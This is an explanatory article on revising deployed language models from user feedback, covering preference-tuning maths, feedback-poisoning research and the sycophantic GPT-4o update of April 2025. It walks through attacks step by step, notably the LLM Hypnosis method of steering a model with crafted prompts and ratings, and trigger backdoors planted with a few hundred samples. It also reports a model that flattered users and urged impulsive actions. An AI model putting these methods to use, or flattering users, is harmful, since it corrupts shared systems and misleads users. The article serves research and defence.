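# Updating deployed AI models from user feedback: manipulation, side effects and safeguards

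## How deployed models are revised from user feedback

Many AI systems keep changing after release. A company deploys a language model, records which replies people liked, rejected or corrected, uses those records to revise the system, then tests and deploys the new version. This repeated cycle is the update loop. Before release, much of the evidence about good and bad replies comes from paid annotators following written instructions. In the update loop, it comes from customers who are using the model for their own tasks and may rate a reply carefully, carelessly or for reasons the company never learns.

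### One turn of the loop

Suppose a user sends a chatbot a prompt asking why a spreadsheet formula returns an error. The model replies with a diagnosis and a new formula, but the new formula also fails. The user might then press a thumbs-down button, type that the formula refers to the wrong column, or give up. The company's servers store the prompt, the reply and the reaction. A separate program converts the reaction into a number, called the reward signal. Training adjusts the model to increase this signal, which makes replies like the failed one less likely. Engineers test the changed model against the old one and release it if the results are good enough. The process then repeats with users' reactions to the new version.

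People can be more or less involved in this process. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that learn from human behaviour, such as health apps and tutoring software. It divides the work into learning while the system runs, analysis between deployments, and redeployment, with human oversight in the analysis stage. An update cycle that takes only hours leaves less time for that stage.

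Users give explicit feedback on purpose, such as by clicking thumbs-down or typing a correction. The company infers implicit feedback from what users do, such as keeping an edit or sending an annoyed follow-up. Explicit feedback is easier to interpret but scarce, while almost every interaction produces implicit feedback. Somebody has to decide what each action means, since a programmer who keeps a suggested edit may have liked it or may not have read it.

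*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) gives a simplified example from a code editor that suggests completions as the programmer types. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which simplifies to p − 0.25. A model that maximises this reward will therefore show a suggestion whenever it estimates at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The engineers set that threshold through the scores they chose for accepted and rejected suggestions, independently of how users behave.

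How often deployed models are updated varies widely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, over about a year. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a code editor, could ship a new checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights) of its coding model as often as every five hours. A personal agent built with the framework described in *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes a training step after every 16 samples from its own user's conversations.

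ChatGPT and Cursor's models are shared, so one person's rating can alter what everyone else receives. An update to a personal agent affects only its owner, which limits the damage from a bad update but also leaves much less data to learn from. Training alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine its replies. A system can instead leave the weights unchanged and write a stored lesson, which is a rule, skill or memory drawn from past episodes, and supply it to the model later. A person can read and delete a stored lesson, but can't do the same with a change spread across billions of weights.

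Wang and colleagues compared these options in a simulation. A language model played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, each with one fixed style preference, and the researchers counted the sessions before the agent reliably met that preference unprompted. Weight training took 10.3 sessions on average when all three users shared one model and 15.0 when each user had a separate model. Two systems that store memories, Mem0 and Cognee, took 15.1 each. For a single user's agent, stored memories did about as well as retraining, and changing weights had an advantage only when users pooled their feedback. The preferences were crude (no bold text, at least 100 tokens, warm phrases) and the simulated users followed their roles faithfully, so the ranking might well reverse with real users.

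### Preference tuning

Preference tuning trains a model to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated replies less likely. Users rate only a fraction of what a model writes, so engineers often fit a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would judge a reply. They usually fit it to comparisons between replies, assuming that the chance of a person preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between the replies' rewards, through an S-shaped curve called the logistic function. Equal rewards give an even split, and a difference of 0.2 gives a split of roughly 55 to 45.

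Training on the reward alone would push the model towards whatever scores highest, including strange text on which the reward model's scores mean nothing. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from an earlier version, the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the objective that most of this work shares. In words, training tries to maximise:

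average reward − β × departure from the reference model

Departure here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new model from the old one. This is the logarithm of a reply's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one, averaged over the new model's replies. It is zero when the two models are identical. The number β sets the strength of the penalty on departure, so a small β permits large changes.

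This objective has an exact solution. For any given prompt,

new probability of a reply = old probability × exp(reward / β) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and the quantity to minimise is the divergence between the new model and the distribution on the right-hand side, plus a term that the new model cannot affect. A divergence is never below zero, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions match.

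Take two replies that the old model gives equally often, with rewards of 0.2 and 0, and set β to 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used. The exponential multiplies the favoured reply's odds by exp(0.2 / 0.1), or about 7.4. Odds of 7.4 to 1 are a probability of about 88%. Scoring some alternatives shows why training should stop there:

| Share of the favoured reply | Average reward | Penalty | Total |
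|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no change) | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 88% | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.143 |
| 100% | 0.200 | 0.069 | 0.131 |

Raising the favoured reply's probability to 100% would add a little reward but a larger penalty. With β at 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues chose for summarising text, the probability would rise only to about 60%.

Under the logistic assumption, a reward difference of 0.2 means that 55 people in 100 prefer the favoured reply, as noted above. The tuned model gives that reply 88 times in 100, so preference tuning at this setting greatly amplifies a narrow majority among raters. A small shift in the ratings can therefore produce a large shift in the model's behaviour, whether honest or dishonest users cause it.

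A reply's probability under the old model matters just as much as its reward. If the favoured reply had started at 1%, the same reward would have raised it only to about 7%, and a reply the old model could never give stays at zero whatever its reward. These results hold for the exact solution, which a real training run only approximates.

Rafailov and colleagues also solved the formula for the reward, expressing each reply's reward in terms of its new and old probabilities. Z cancels when two replies to the same prompt are compared, so their method can train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) still calls the underlying objective standard, and presents its solution as a generalised form of Bayes' rule in which the reference model supplies the prior belief and the reward supplies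 the evidence.

The reference model has two jobs. It keeps the new model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the replies from collapsing into a few high-scoring formulas. Some developers now leave the penalty out when a fixed rule can check the answer, as in mathematics. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that dropping it risks reward hacking where the reward comes from a learned model or from another language model acting as judge. (Reward hacking means raising the reward signal in a way that does not do what the reward was meant to measure.)

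Ackermann and colleagues also analysed training in rounds, where each round uses the previous round's result as its new reference model. If the reward does not change, k rounds at penalty strength β give the same result as one round at strength β/k. In the example above, a second round would raise the favoured reply from 88% to about 98%. Their result covers stages within a single training run. It applies less exactly to successive product releases, because new feedback changes the reward each time, but a developer can still keep every update close to the previous one and end up far from the first release. This drift is not always harmful. In their experiments, resetting the reference model gave better results on a stand-in for the true reward than one long run with a weaker penalty, although the trained reward model scored the two about the same.

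### Why update at all

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper advocating continual reinforcement learning, that a company usually shouldn't freeze its model, even though freezing it would avoid all of this. A checkers program that has provably solved the game has nothing left to learn, but most deployed systems face a world too large for any fixed behavior within their reach to be best in every situation. The system's own outputs also change its users, outside conditions shift, operators revise their goals, and situations arise that training never contained. They conclude that if the system still receives a signal of how well it is doing, the best available agent is one that keeps learning from it. Freezing the agent "leaves performance on the table", as when a coding assistant keeps making the same rejected suggestion while the log of rejections grows.

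Their examples vary in strength. After this kind of training, Cursor's completion model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. But those are the company's own figures against its previous model, and they don't separate the benefit of continual updating from that of one good retraining on the same data. The ride-hailing company Lyft tested a continually learning system for matching drivers to riders by alternating it with the old one, and credited it with over $30 million in extra revenue a year. Lyft's test is better evidence, but for an easier problem, because a completed ride is a much clearer outcome than a satisfactory conversation.

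Behdin and colleagues respond to the objection that companies already adapt by retraining periodically. They accept that this can be a legitimate way of learning, and mainly criticise leaving its timing and direction to human judgement. For language models, their argument therefore supports using feedback after release, but gives no particular reason to prefer a five-hour cycle to a five-month one.

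Safety is the harder objection to continual learning, since engineers can test a frozen model at length and catalogue its failures before anyone depends on it. The paper responds that a frozen model in a changing world either degrades or needs human intervention, and that both carry risks. This shows that freezing a model is risky, but not that continual learning is safer. The paper also advises operators to monitor the model constantly and keep a fallback version ready, which suggests that continual learning still leaves them with a lot of work.

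All of this also depends on having a feedback signal that can be trusted, as Behdin and colleagues acknowledge. They count click-through rates, revenue and acceptance rates as reliable feedback, which overstates their reliability, at least for chatbots.

### Three sources of trouble

Imagine that after an update a chatbot begins to praise weak business plans. Three quite different faults could lie behind it.

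Somebody may have falsified the feedback. The people behind a group of accounts could have given gushing replies a thumbs-up because they wanted the model to gush, perhaps about one product. Feedback poisoning means giving false or contrived feedback so that the next update serves the attacker's aim. Because the ratings don't reflect what the raters thought of the replies, the company needs to change how it collects and weights them, for instance by limiting the influence of any one account.

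Sincere ratings can also distort a model, because people like praise. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after it made the model flatter users, and named an added reward based on thumbs ratings as a likely contributor. Looking for dishonest accounts would not have solved that problem. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chat models in production, traces similar distortions to ordinary habits. Users often skip the thumbs-up when the model asks a clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer that follows, so a model that predicts thumbs-up favours long answers over questions. They also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, during thanks and goodbyes, which rewards pleasantries. The developers chose not to train directly on these signals and used them only as extra scores when ranking candidate replies.

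When users' honest approval rewards the wrong thing, the company has to change what it measures, because predicting that approval more accurately doesn't fix the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on "Love" reactions, a sparse form of explicit feedback. Across ten past updates, the model's predictions correlated with the live rate of these reactions at 0.95. But the paper warns that, used alone, the model would put too much weight on positive tone, and recommends combining it with separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

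In the remaining case, the feedback was honest and correct, but the system applied it too broadly. For example, users discussing a bereavement might reasonably ask for a gentler tone, and training might then make the model gentler everywhere, even when it reviews business plans. The formula for preference tuning doesn't account for this, because its derivation assumes that training can set the replies to each prompt independently. In a real network, the same weights produce the replies to every prompt, so a change made for one prompt can affect others that nobody rated. The departure penalty offers limited help, since training measures departure only on the prompts it uses. Cleaner ratings or a better measure of what grieving users need would not prevent the problem. The company has to test the updated model on requests unrelated to the complaint and find ways to limit the correction to the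 conversations that need it.

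## How users can poison the ratings that train a model

Feedback poisoning works only if dishonest feedback gets into the training data and the next version of the system learns from it. Both happened with spam filters long before chatbots were common. It is much less clear that either happened with Microsoft's Tay, the best-known story of users corrupting an AI system.

### Tay and the spam filters

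Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, in March 2016 and withdrew it after about a day, by which time it had posted a stream of racist and sexist messages. In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, a vice president, blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability that the company had overlooked, but did not say what it was. *Microsoft creates human like chatbot* (2016), in the student newspaper The Johns Hopkins News-Letter, describes a feature that may have been the vulnerability. Tay would repost whatever a user wrote after the words "repeat after me". A program can do that without any change to its weights, so Tay may not have learned hatred from its users, although people often tell the story that way.

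Other accounts suggest that Tay may have learned from its conversations. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes a claim on Tay's website that the bot got smarter the more people chatted with it, and Lee wrote that Microsoft expected the system to improve through interaction. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* says Tay went from parroting users to writing inflammatory messages of its own. Those messages could have come from retraining, from recent conversation still in use, or from text Tay had learned from before release. None of these accounts reports that Microsoft retrained the model on users' messages that day. Tay is good evidence that hostile users will look for ways to make a public bot misbehave, but it reveals little about feedback poisoning.

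Gmail is a better-documented case. *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how Google's filter used clicks on the "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons. The filter combined these clicks with its own automatic classifications to count spam and wanted mail from each sending address and domain. It turned the counts into a reputation score and immediately labelled mail from senders with very low scores as spam. User reports also helped train the filter's rules.

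Many users rarely or never clicked either button, and few looked through their spam folder for wanted mail. When honest reports are that scarce, a modest number of dishonest ones can make up a large part of the evidence. Spammers also created thousands of accounts from which to click. To get past the puzzles meant to block automated sign-ups, they had other people solve them, some for pay and some without knowing what the puzzles were for.

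In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) describes first-hand how some of the most advanced spammer groups reported huge quantities of spam as *not* spam, trying to shift the boundary between what the spam filter blocked and what it let through. He counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He gives no figure for how far any of them moved the filter, so their success is unknown, but they show that people with money at stake will attack a feedback system repeatedly.

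A spammer has a big advantage over a chatbot user because the spammer both writes and labels the email, whereas the user can only rate whatever reply the model writes.

### Attacks in which the attacker writes the replies

In most early research on poisoning language models, the attacker had more power than a chatbot user has. The research studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is preference tuning with a reward model fitted to people's comparisons between replies, and the attacker could tamper with those comparisons.

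*RLHFPoison* (2023) corrupted the rankings used to train the reward model. The attack was less effective because it reached the chat model only indirectly. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) tested an attacker who marks harmful replies as preferred whenever the prompt contains a secret trigger phrase. It found RLHF "surprisingly robust" to this, even with no checks for dishonest labels. It suggested that human annotators disagree so often that RLHF already has to tolerate many wrong labels. It also warned that poisoning could become a bigger problem if developers automatically took in feedback from millions of untrusted chat users.

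Developers can save money by training on public preference datasets, but an attacker can insert new pairs of replies into them. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) studied this attack and reports that poisoned preferences are difficult to detect, which makes filtering, the usual defence against poisoned data, ineffective. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) studied poisoning in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from Rafailov and colleagues that needs no reward model.

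All of this assumed access that an ordinary customer lacks. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) explains why even an attacker with access to the data may struggle. A preference label records only a choice between two replies, so its effect on the trained model is indirect and hard to predict, and someone who can only flip existing labels can't add new comparisons. By contrast, a chatbot user can't change anyone else's labels but can start as many new conversations as the service allows.

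### An attack through prompts and ratings alone

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) examines what such a user could do. It lists three reasons why developers have regarded user ratings as fairly safe. First, combining many people's ratings should dilute any one person's. Second, researchers have often described preference tuning as shallow, changing tone, style and willingness to refuse but not factual knowledge. Third, users can't dictate the replies they rate.

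The attack gets around the last of these. The attacker writes a prompt that gives the model two replies, one ordinary and one that serves the attacker, and has it choose between them at random. The attacker gives a thumbs-up when the model produces the reply they want, and can also give a thumbs-down when it produces the ordinary one. After many repetitions, the company's log contains replies the model actually wrote, with ratings from a real user. The attacker hopes that if the company trains on them, the model will favour the attacker's reply when other people ask a normal question on the same subject.

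Hilel and colleagues give three conditions for this attack to work. The attacker's prompt must resemble the normal question closely enough that the training also changes the model's answer to that question. The model must give the reply the attacker wants reasonably often, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. It also must not give that reply every time, because then training can't make the reply any more likely.

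### Why an uncertain model is easiest to move

The second and third conditions work against each other, and a short calculation shows where they balance. Suppose the model gives reply A with probability p and reply B with probability 1 − p. Its weights determine a score s, the logarithm of the odds of A over B, so p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). Training changes p by changing s.

When the user approves of A, training increases the logarithm of A's probability. That logarithm rises with s at the rate 1 − p, so an approved reply pushes s hard if A was unlikely and barely at all if A was nearly certain. But A appears in only a fraction p of the conversations. The average push per conversation is therefore:

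p × (1 − p)

Thumbs-down ratings on B double this. B appears in a fraction 1 − p of conversations, and making it less likely pushes s upwards at the rate p, which adds p(1 − p). The total, 2p(1 − p), also peaks when p is one half, because the slope of p(1 − p) is 1 − 2p, which is zero there.

| Probability of the attacker's reply | Relative push, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 |
| 10% | 0.09 |
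| 50% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.0099 |

On average, a conversation shifts the model about 25 times as much when the model gives the attacker's preferred reply half the time as when it gives that reply 1% of the time. Each thumbs-up has a larger effect when the reply is rare, because the effect is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the reply. But at 1%, the attacker would need about 100 conversations to see the reply once and rate it.

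The calculation fits the training method that Hilel and colleagues used. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead of pairs. For each rated reply it minimises

1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

where σ is the logistic function, f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and β sets the strength of the tie to the reference model. The term r is the logarithm of the reply's new probability divided by its probability under the reference model, and z is the new model's average departure from the reference model on that prompt. Before the first training step the two models are identical, so r and z are both zero. The slope of the logistic function at zero is one quarter, which means that every rated reply starts with the same weight, β/4. The initial push on s is then 2p(1 − p) multiplied by that constant.

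In the exact solution for preference tuning, a given reward also changes the probability of a reply much more when the model already gives that reply about half the time than when it rarely does.

All this applies to the attacker's own prompt, which is designed to make the model's answer uncertain. When someone else asks the normal question, the invented answer may start with a probability close to zero. The change has to carry over between prompts through the weights they share, and the formula doesn't predict how much of it will.

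### Choosing a false statement and volunteering one

Hilel and colleagues measured this carry-over on Zephyr-7B-beta, an openly available chat model with seven billion parameters. Their training set had 2,000 rated replies, 200 from the simulated attacker and 1,800 from UltraFeedback, a public dataset standing in for ordinary users. The researchers invented two things to teach the model about, one of them an African jungle animal called a wag. After one pass through the data, they asked the model which of two statements about the invented thing was correct, and counted the attack as successful whenever the model gave the attacker's statement the higher probability.

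| Condition | Attacker's statement chosen |
|---|---|
| Before training | 5% |
| Prompts and ratings only | 51% |
| The same, with the normal question included in the prompt | 65% |
| Attacker writes training examples directly | 97% |

The model's score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, fell only from 63.2% to 62.9% when the attacker had direct access, and stayed around 60% in the attacks through ratings. A developer who checked only a general benchmark would have missed the change.

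These results are strong evidence that preference tuning affects more than style. But it is much easier to get a model to choose a false statement from two options than to get it to volunteer that statement. Suppose that, when asked what a wag is, the model gives a particular correct description in 1 of every 1,000 answers and the invented one in 1 of every 100,000. If poisoning makes the invented description 200 times as likely, it will appear in 1 of every 500 answers. The poisoning would count as a complete success on a test that compares the two descriptions, because the invented one is now more likely than the correct one, but 499 of every 500 answers would not contain it.

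The training and test material may also overlap. The paper's appendix describes splitting the questions and answers into training and test sets, but it lists a single file of invented facts as a source for both. Part of the score could therefore reflect sentences that had already been rewarded during training.

The April 2026 revision of the paper reports what the model wrote when it was free to answer in its own words. Invented facts mostly did not appear. They reached 16% only when 5,000 of the 10,000 training examples were poisoned, a share that no attacker on a popular service could plausibly supply. But when the attacker rewarded programs that skip the check on a website's security certificate, the tuned model produced code with this flaw in 60% of its outputs. The flaw lets an eavesdropper intercept the connection.

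The most likely reason for the difference is that the insecure code requires a smaller change to the model's answer. The insecure program differs from the secure one in a single setting, which the model can already write. To describe a wag as a jungle animal, the model has to change its answer from the first few words. If this explanation is right, the attack is most dangerous where a small, familiar change can do harm, as is often the case in code. But one vulnerability is too small a sample to confirm it.

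The training method also mattered. The revision also reports results for DPO, where the effects were only 11% and 5%. The abstract of *LLM Hypnosis* in the ICLR 2026 listing reports that the effects persist under both KTO and DPO, and concludes that the weakness does not depend on the training method. Some effect may survive the change of method, but the difference in size would matter a great deal to a developer choosing between KTO and DPO.

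*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap between preferring a reply and writing it when the attacker supplies the text. After DPO training on data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned, Pythia preferred the attacker's reply in 98.7% of the poisoned pairs, up from 6.5%, and Qwen in 99.6%, up from 1.3%. This preference only partly carried over to the models' replies to new prompts. The paper's tentative explanation is that DPO rewards the difference in probability between two replies and does not directly maximise the probability of the poisoned one, so a model can satisfy it by making the rejected reply even less likely.

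### Two figures that differ between versions

The revised paper changed two numbers from the July 2025 version that matter for judging how difficult the attack is. The first comes from an experiment with false financial news, such as a one-day fall of 9% in the S&P 500. Hilel and colleagues used four headlines and trained 240 models for each combination of poisoned examples (0 to 1,000) and ordinary ones (0 to 10,000). With 10,000 ordinary examples, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time.

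In the original version, that 73% came from adding 1,000 poisoned examples, about 9% of the total. The revision gives the ratio as 1 to 100, which would mean 100 poisoned examples, or about 1%. The original's discussion section fits the smaller number slightly better, because it says the attack works against ordinary feedback "orders of magnitude larger", and the 10,000 ordinary examples are only one order of magnitude more than 1,000. But the passage reporting the result explicitly gives a range of 0 to 1,000 poisoned examples. Until the team clarifies this, 1,000 is the safer figure to use because it makes the weaker claim.

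When trained on the same 10,000 ordinary examples and no poisoned ones, the model already chose the false headline 32% of the time, so the attack added 41 percentage points. The researchers attribute the 32% to a small model's tendency to make things up.

The second discrepancy concerns the insecure code. The main text of the original version reports 5,000 training examples, 40% of them poisoned (2,000), and a success rate of 53%. The revision reports 2,000 training examples, 10% of them poisoned (200). This time the original contradicts itself, because the caption to its results chart gives 2,000 examples and 10% for every experiment shown, including the one on code, and its discussion of the code result mentions a few hundred poisoned ratings. The figure of 200 therefore looks right for the revised result. The original's 53% may well come from a separate, larger run. It isn't directly comparable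 with the revision's 60%, because the original scored which of several replies the model rated more probable, while the revision counted insecure outputs.

### Whether the number or the share matters

People who disagree about how serious feedback poisoning is mostly disagree about whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the ratings or a fixed number. Suppose a company trains on a million ratings. If an attacker needs 10% of them, they must submit 100,000 dishonest ratings, which would take a large organisation. If a few hundred are enough regardless of the total, one patient person could submit them, unless the company limits how much each account can contribute.

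The news experiment offers some evidence that diluting poisoned examples with ordinary ones helps only a little. With 1,000 poisoned examples and 2,000 ordinary ones, the false headline won 85% of the time, up from about 27% without poisoning. Raising the ordinary examples to 10,000 cut the poisoned share from 33% to 9%, but the false headline still won 73% of the time, according to the original version's figures. That drop is much smaller than one would expect if success depended mainly on the poisoned share.

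Far larger experiments support the same conclusion. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted documents in the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

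Souly and colleagues' second set of experiments is more relevant here because it updated finished chatbots instead of training models from scratch. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mix of clean data and poisoned examples that taught it to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They repeated the work on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's customer fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the model switch to German after the trigger more than 80% of the time, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In a curve fitted to the results, the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so in practice it hardly grows at all.

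Clean examples probably offer so little protection because they are unrelated to the behaviour the attacker is targeting. Training on thousands of cooking questions should not change how a model responds to a nonsense phrase that appears in none of them. On this view, only examples that bear on the same behaviour can counteract the poisoned ones, and few or none exist for a trigger the attacker has chosen.

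That is also the main reason to be cautious about applying the result to ratings. Hilel and colleagues' attack uses no trigger, because it targets questions that ordinary people ask. Honest users of a real service also ask about the Federal Reserve, and some will give a thumbs-down to an answer that invents an emergency. The experiments did not include such opposing ratings. They simulated ordinary feedback with ratings on unrelated subjects, taken from a dataset on which Zephyr had already trained. A near-constant number of poisoned ratings is therefore most plausible for obscure subjects that only the attacker rates, and less plausible for popular ones.

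The two attacks also differ in how training uses the data. Souly and colleagues let the attacker write the text and trained the model to imitate it. They did not test preference tuning. An attacker limited to ratings has less control over the text and depends on the effect carrying over from one prompt to another. If the company uses the ratings to fit a reward model, the effect must also carry through the reward model to the model being trained.

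The number of poisoned examples needed varied a good deal with training details, even within these experiments. The GPT-3.5-turbo attack needed 20 at the highest learning rate tested (the size of the adjustment at each step) and 90 at the lowest. The order of the examples also mattered. When the poisoned examples came first, the success rate of the Llama attack fell almost to zero after about 100,000 clean examples. Training aimed at the planted behaviour weakened it much faster. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples of German questions answered in English brought the attack's success rate below 30%.

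This suggests that in an update loop, a single burst of poisoned ratings might fade over later rounds of training, and an attacker who wanted a lasting effect might have to keep supplying them. That fading is not reliable, because Souly and colleagues found that it varied with how the poisoned examples had been mixed into training, and they couldn't explain why.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) complicates the rule. It trained models to answer Michael in German while leaving their other answers alone. The models' weights were adjusted after each batch of 128 examples. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the effect once there were more than about 63,500 clean examples, which is when batches contained less than one poisoned example on average. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the highest success rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62% at every amount of clean data tested,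 even at 400,000 clean examples, when there was only about one poisoned example for every two batches. Dilution seems to work below some number of poisoned examples and to do very little above it.

Diluting the poisoned data with clean data could even strengthen the attack, which is the result the paper's title refers to. When trained only on poisoned examples, Gemma-3-4b-it, a small model from Google, did not learn the German rule at all from 15,000 examples and needed about 50,000. A plausible reason is that a rule with an exception is easier to learn from data that contains both the exception and the normal case.

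The number of poisoned examples is therefore a better guide to the risk than their share, provided that few honest examples concern the same behaviour. A company shouldn't assume that having many users makes it safe. But a figure like 250 poisoned examples can't be applied directly to thumbs-up ratings. Hilel and colleagues' news experiment used at most 10,000 examples of ordinary feedback, and a popular chatbot could collect far more between updates.

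### What is unknown about commercial systems

Hilel and colleagues ran their experiments on a single small model that they controlled, not a live service. They acknowledge that companies may already have private filters that stop this kind of poisoning, and they contacted the major providers to help them respond. Souly and colleagues used a commercial service, but its customers upload the training examples themselves, so the result does not show whether a rating in a chat window ever reaches a shared model.

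Companies do not generally publish what fraction of ratings they train on, how many they accept from one account, or whether they discard conversations in which the user supplied the possible answers. Checking for such conversations would probably catch the simplest form of the attack, since several hundred prompts offering the same choice would look odd to anyone who examined them. Hilel and colleagues did not test this check or any other filter.

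The effect of poisoned ratings would also depend on how developers use ratings. Poisoned ratings would act more directly on a model trained to earn a thumbs-up, like the withdrawn GPT-4o update, than on the *CharacterFlywheel* models, whose developers used thumbs-up ratings only to help rank candidate replies.

Secrecy also hampers attackers. Someone who submits false ratings can't see whether the company kept them, and can learn whether they worked only by questioning the next version. Each attempt could take months to check at the pace of the major GPT-4o updates, but at Cursor's fastest pace an attacker could find out the same day and adjust.

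## How training on user approval produces flattery and manipulation

Training on user approval can make a model behave badly even when every rating is sincere. Users give a thumbs-up to replies they like, including some that serve them badly, and training makes such replies more common. One result is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is an unusually well-documented case because OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong.

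### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update to ChatGPT users on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out the following week, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. It describes the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributes them to too much focus on short-term feedback.

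OpenAI's longer post, of 2 May, describes the training in more detail. OpenAI often tests small changes separately and then combines them into one update. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

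OpenAI called this an early assessment. It said each change may have contributed, and that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy broadly. Neither post reports an experiment that removed one change at a time, so OpenAI did not establish how much of the flattery the thumbs ratings caused.

Before release, OpenAI ran the model on prepared sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which users randomly got the old or the new version, and the small number of people who tried the new one seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had not explicitly included sycophancy in their hands-on testing, and some of them were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The release process had no specific test for sycophancy either, although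 OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later described this as the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a weak check on this fault. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so they mostly measure whether users like the replies. A model trained partly to please users should do well on such a test whether or not its replies are good.

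The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* relays New York Times reporting that a version of ChatGPT known internally as HH won the A/B tests because users returned more often, and that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's post mentions only vaguer concerns. If the warning was that specific, the company's main failure was ignoring its testers, and better tests alone would not have prevented it. The Decoder's account is second-hand, so it is hard to establish how specific the warning was.

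OpenAI watched the new version for two days and by Sunday had concluded that it was misbehaving. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, and this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The rollback ended about five days after the release began.

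OpenAI then promised to consider blocking a release over problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination (making things up), even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, consider letting volunteers try updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In the shorter post, OpenAI also said it planned to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

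### How the weights can tip a model towards flattery

OpenAI's posts don't give the weights on its reward signals, so the numbers in this example are purely illustrative. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan, and the model can reply honestly or with flattery. The honest reply leads by 0.5 on the primary reward, and the flattering reply leads by 0.3 on user ratings. If the primary reward has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings have a weight of 0.2, the honest reply's overall lead is:

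0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.34

With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the result changes sign:

0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.3 = −0.06

The flattering reply now earns more, although users and the primary reward judge both replies exactly as before.

The size of the lead determines how often the model flatters. The table below uses the exact solution for preference tuning, with β = 0.1, and assumes the old model gave the two replies equally often.

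| Weight on primary reward | Weight on ratings | Honest reply's lead | Share of flattering replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 27% |
| 0.375 | 0.625 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.06 | 65% |

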